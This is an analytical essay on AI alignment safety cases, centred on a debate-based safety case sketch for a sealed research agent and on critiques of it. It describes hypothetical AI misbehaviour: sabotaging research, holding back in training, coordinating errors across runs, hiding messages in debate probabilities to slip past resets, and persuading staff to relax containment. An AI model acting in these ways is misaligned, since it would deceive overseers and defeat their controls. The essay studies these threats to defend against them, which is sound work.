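This notation suits a combination of proposals because it allows any kind of evidence. A theorem can support one claim, an experiment with human judges another, and a security test a third. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early framework for AI, sorts safety arguments into four groups. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe, and a control argument is that safeguards would prevent one. A trustworthiness argument is that the system would behave well even though it could do harm, and a deference argument relies on the judgment of other AI systems that people have reason to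 trust. Debate, amplification and most of the other training proposals belong in a trustworthiness argument.

### A research assistant in a sealed data centre

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) was the first detailed sketch of a trustworthiness argument, and UK AISI based its list of alignment problems on it. It describes a hypothetical AI company that uses a slightly superhuman language model for its own AI research. One copy of the model, the oracle, discusses ideas with staff but cannot run code, and the company monitors its conversations. Another copy, the agent, runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection. Staff send the agent a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, and receive something like a research paper, which would have taken people one or two weeks to produce. They then reset the data centre.

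The main danger Buhl and colleagues consider is sabotage, in which the agent produces false research. The agent might also send out malicious code or escape, but they work through only the argument about sabotage. A full safety case would also need an argument covering the oracle, which could manipulate or blackmail staff, and one showing that using both copies together adds no new risk.

The company trains the agent through debate and keeps training it while it is in use. It holds a debate on each of the agent's actions, for example on whether it is the right next step, and retrains the model at regular intervals. The company checks the finished paper more strictly, holding several debates about it and using it only if it passes them all. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each debate, and the results were independent, it would pass five debates about once in 3,000 attempts. However,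 a paper with a flaw that human judges always overlook would pass every time.

### The four claims

Buhl and colleagues call an agent honest if its answers are correct. Their argument needs all four of the claims below.

| Claim | What would support it | What is missing | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: both debaters have come close to their best play | A proof that such players can exist with realistic computing power; little gain from further training | Evidence that the model is not holding back | Researchers in interpretability and learning theory |
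| Accuracy: debaters who play that well are wrong in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′ | A proof that debate matches an exhaustive search of the arguments; trials of human judges | Evidence that research questions are stable enough and that judges have few systematic errors | Complexity theorists and cognitive scientists |
| Drift: in use, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε | Continued training | Evidence that the company has set this up correctly | Machine-learning engineers |
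| Setting: a system with error rate ε cannot cause unacceptable harm | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | A reliable figure for that number, and evidence that the sealed set-up will hold | Security specialists and researchers in AI control in the narrow sense |

The training claim has the largest gap. Buhl and colleagues think the main obstacle is exploration hacking, but they call this "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for evidence blank. They also have little evidence that training could find the best play in a reasonable time. Computers can quickly solve some simple games whose strategies fit in a table, but debate is much more complicated. A model may have learned some things only from many examples, and justifying them step by step might take enormous arguments.

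One commenter on the forum version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* argued that solving exploration hacking in general would involve most of the difficulty of alignment. A general solution would have to make a model reveal anything it knew that people could check, even a secret password it would never find by trial and error. This is a serious objection to any plan that needs a guarantee for every possible system, but less serious if the plan only has to cover a slightly superhuman system. The commenter thought developers could well handle some cases of exploration hacking at some levels of ability.

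Nobody can directly check the answers to very hard research questions, so Buhl and colleagues argue for the accuracy claim by comparing debate with an imaginary procedure, M. M works through every possible argument and counterargument and consults simulated human judges about each. Running M would take far too much computation. But if debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and M is nearly always right even after small changes to its inputs, then debate is nearly always right too.

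The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished in May 2025. The evidence that debate can match M has improved since then, but there has been less progress on whether M itself is right. For example, a debater might claim that a program is reliable, meaning that it rarely crashes, and also that reliable programs need no supervision, where "reliable" means that they never mislead anyone. A judge who sees only one of these subclaims at a time might accept both. Debate with cross-examination can catch this shift in meaning, but prover-estimator debate cannot. Developers would also have to show that human judges are accurate and that the simulation copies them faithfully.

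Buhl and colleagues expect the same structure to work for better methods of scalable oversight. With recursive reward modelling, for example, developers could keep much of the argument about the setting but would need a new accuracy argument showing that the helpers' mistakes do not build up. With imitative amplification, the model learns to imitate a target rather than play a game, so the training claim would be that it imitates the target closely.

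### When a few errors are tolerable

The claims about drift and setting depend on low stakes, a condition Buhl and colleagues take from Christiano. Let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do, and k the number of decisions the system makes before its developers retrain it. The stakes are low if ρk is small compared with everything that could be lost. Suppose a travel agency's planner can lose at most £200 on a booking and is retrained after every 50 bookings. A sudden fault could cost up to £10,000 before retraining could correct it, which a large agency could afford. If a single booking could bankrupt the agency, even retraining after every booking would come too late to prevent the loss.

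For sabotage, Buhl and colleagues count bad actions. Let Z be the smallest number of bad actions that would ruin a piece of research without the final check catching it. The table shows an example where the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and its errors are independent.

| Error rate | Bad actions needed (Z) | Chance of sabotage in one run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | About one in nine million |
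| 0.1% | 3 | 8% |
| 1% | 10 | 54% |

The result depends heavily on two numbers that nobody has measured. Z could also fall over time, because a model that keeps learning may find ways to sabotage research in fewer steps.

A hostile agent also would not spread its errors at random. An average error rate of 0.1% allows ten bad actions over ten runs of 1,000 actions each, which is enough for sabotage if all ten come in one run. The company resets the data centre partly to stop runs from coordinating. But copies of the same model might follow the same rule without communicating, for example by behaving perfectly except when the research is about detecting deception.

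Marie Buhl (Marie_DB on the forum) agreed with a sceptical commenter that the setting claim was the weakest part of the sketch. She said the team had underemphasised the chance that the set-up would fail, perhaps because the system persuaded staff to relax it or interfered with its own training. Neither the drift claim nor the setting claim holds where a single error could be catastrophic. The team suggests holding debates on many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, but accepts that this would only partly fix the problem. They conclude that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

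### Joint and separate arguments

Suppose each of the four claims is 90% likely to be true. The argument depends on all four, and if they are independent, the probability that all are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If they are not independent, the probability can be anywhere from 60% to 90%. The minimum occurs when no two claims can be false together, because the four 10% chances of failure then add up to 40%, and the maximum occurs when all four can only be false together.

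The remaining 34% in the independent case is the probability that this argument fails, not the probability of a disaster, since the system may still be safe if the argument fails. For example, a model that never reached its best play in debate might still be honest, but the developers would have no good reason to rely on that.

Work on the weakest claim usually helps the most. If the training claim were only 50% likely to be true and the other three were still 90% likely, the chance of all four being true would be 36%. Making the other three certain would raise that chance only to 50%, while raising the training claim to 90% would bring it to 66%. The claims also affect each other. For example, Buhl and colleagues point out that getting a model to explore every rewarding strategy is much more useful if the reward is known to favour correct answers.

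A separate argument for the same claim can make a case stronger. Suppose interpretability research has a 70% chance of showing, without relying on debate, that the agent makes few errors in use. The debate argument for that conclusion needs the claims about training, accuracy and drift, which have a 73% chance of all being true. If the two arguments are independent, both fail about 8% of the time, so at least one succeeds 92% of the time. Both still need the setting claim, which is 90% likely, so the total falls to 83%. That is much higher than the 66% from debate alone, but more evidence about the agent's honesty could not raise the total above 90%.

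Overlapping failures help when an argument needs every claim to be true, but hurt when two arguments are supposed to back each other up, as with layered safeguards. They help in the first case because the more the failures overlap, the fewer the possible cases in which at least one claim fails.

Buhl and colleagues suggested that independent arguments might together make a decent safety case even if each had flaws. A year later, three of the four, writing with a new colleague, were more cautious. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that an overall assessment can be badly wrong even if the uncertainty in each study is estimated correctly, because those uncertainties are correlated. Studies share methods, human researchers share biases, and AI researchers may share the same weights and training data. For example, if ten experiments use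 the same test of honesty and that test does not measure honesty, together they provide almost no reason to trust a model, even though they may look like ten separate reasons.

They add that neither debate nor recursive reward modelling has a good solution to this problem. This matters for the debate sketch because the agent may be asked to do alignment research, and its papers could become evidence in the next model's safety case.

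### True answers that serve a hidden purpose

A safety case can fail even if each of its guarantees holds, because some kinds of harm may fall outside all of them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes such a gap. Debate rewards a correct verdict, but a debater can usually reach that verdict in several ways, choosing which true points to make and how to present them. In the paper's example, a debater asked whether a bridge is unsafe can prove that it is by picking evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance was to blame, which nobody had asked about.

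Holland and colleagues analyse this mathematically for doubly-efficient debate. Alice goes through a long computation and, at each step, states the probability that the next digit is 1. Bob can stop her if he thinks she is wrong. Because both estimate the probabilities by sampling, the rules have to allow small differences, which Alice can use to send a message. She adds a small amount, Δ, to each probability if the answer to some hidden yes-or-no question is yes, and subtracts Δ if it is no. Holland and colleagues prove that her chance of winning barely changes if Δ is small enough. But over T steps, the information she reveals about the hidden answer grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until she has revealed a substantial share of it.

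The leak is slow. In the proof's most favourable case for Alice, she can use a Δ of about 0.0004, so Δ²T reaches 1 after roughly six million steps. However, debate is mainly meant for checking computations that are too long for people to check themselves.

In the debate safety case, the accuracy claim limits the number of wrong answers, and the setting claim is about how many wrong answers would do serious harm. A true but slanted statement doesn't count towards either number, so the agent could stay within its error limit and still steer the company's research. Buhl and colleagues partly anticipated this by listing slow sabotage through misleading but technically true statements as a defeater. Holland and colleagues show that an accuracy guarantee can hold in full even while such sabotage happens.

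The same kind of leak might also weaken the separation between runs. The company resets the data centre after each run but continues to train the model on debates. If earlier versions hid information in the debate transcripts, later versions might learn it in training. The training that supports the drift claim would then carry messages past the resets that support the setting claim.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object when Alice's figures are biased in the same direction over many steps. By checking 100 steps together, he can detect a bias about a tenth the size of the smallest he could detect in one step, though this gives the judge more work. This catches a steady bias, but if Alice changed direction in a prearranged pattern, her deviations would cancel out. Holland and colleagues claim only to have limited the strategy they studied. They did not test language models,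 so it is unclear whether trained debaters would learn to behave this way.

### Objections from safety engineers

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without enough of the practice behind it. In the industries that developed the method, beginning with British nuclear power in 1965, work on a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Researchers in AI alignment mostly argue about whether a finished model is safe to release. The paper draws a comparison with aircraft engines, which engineers trust because of careful decisions throughout development, not only because test flights ended without a crash.

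Feakins and colleagues also accuse AI researchers of misusing safety-case methods. One template supports a claim about cyberattacks with evidence but no argument for why that evidence is enough. An influential paper recommends using "risk cases" alongside safety cases, although the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases and the UK Ministry of Defence has rejected them. If AI researchers do not adopt the methods, the record of safety cases elsewhere is no reason to trust theirs. The result could be "paper safety", in which documents serve only to rubber-stamp a decision. Feakins and colleagues take this idea from the official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

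The proposed process starts with identifying hazards, then removing or reducing each one, and recording who accepts the risk that remains. A worked example covers two hazards, a deceptive model and a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, with controls during development, at release and afterwards. To deal with the weapons risk, for example, developers might train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add safeguards for the requests that still get through.

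Feakins and colleagues include the debate sketch in their list of alignment safety cases, but their criticism only partly applies to it. The sketch's central evidence is about how developers train the model, and this training continues while the model is in use. The notation also requires an argument between every piece of evidence and the claim it supports. But Buhl and colleagues start from a pretrained model and say little about data selection, company management or the model's retirement.

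Better engineering practice would fill those gaps, but it would not provide the missing science. A deceptive model might behave better when it recognises a test, which an engine cannot do, and no list of controls tells developers how to rule that out. The usual British standard for acceptable risk is also hard to apply. It requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, so the person responsible can stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the harm from an existential catastrophe seems infinite and offer this standard as a way to handle it. But no cost is out of proportion to an infinite harm, so people would first have to agree on what a small reduction in the risk is worth.

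### Effects on judgement

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that researchers who write safety cases will think less clearly about whether a model is safe because they have set out to show that it is. He expects the effect to be worse in a company that would go ahead anyway and wants to look good. He would rather have companies publish risk reports, which collect the evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with staff. Outside experts with no conflict of interest would review the reports.

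Greenblatt considers the objection that asking for risk reports rather than safety cases gives up too much, because developers should have to prove that their models are safe. When evidence is scarce, a company's failure to show that its model is safe sounds like a reason to stop, while the lack of proof that it is dangerous sounds like permission to continue. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but he expects them to write bad safety cases and doubts that pointing this out would prompt strong action. He would still let a company include a safety case in its risk report for reviewers to criticise, so the disagreement is mostly about which document should be the main one.

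A reader replied that calling the document a risk report would hardly make staff more willing to write about extreme dangers. Joshua Clymer, who led the work on the 2024 framework, also replied. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a survey of experts' views, he reports that thinking about safety cases improved his understanding of the risks by making him consider faults too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear in use. He still prefers risk reports for now because they take less work and are easier to defend politically. Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt's criticism applies to how AI researchers use safety cases, since safety engineers expect a safety case to gather evidence about risk throughout development.

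Having to list defeaters also gives some protection against wishful thinking. Buhl and colleagues left several spaces for evidence blank and judged their own argument weak. But they were writing for a government institute and had no product to release, so their frankness is weak evidence of how a company's staff would behave.

Risk reports can have gaps too. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's first risk report, says that the 104-page report conspicuously omits some risks and should include a section on risks not considered. Readers of a risk report, like readers of a safety case, therefore need an explanation of why the list of dangers is complete.

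Neither document is much use if the people relying on it do not understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that tight deadlines and AI-written documents can now result in a coherent safety case that nobody involved really understands. They propose that the decision-maker write a statement of what they understand. Tests would check whether that person can explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. The statement would also list what the person does not understand and whether those gaps matter.

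They also want anyone writing a safety case to look for false simplifications and ask whether each is close enough to the truth for the decision. The debate sketch contains several, such as treating simulated judges as people and separate runs as fully isolated.

Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The analysis led them to change both the system and the argument for its safety, but they have not yet given the tests to real decision-makers. They also concluded that customers like this one would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model. The model's developer would have to write it, and developers do not currently do so.
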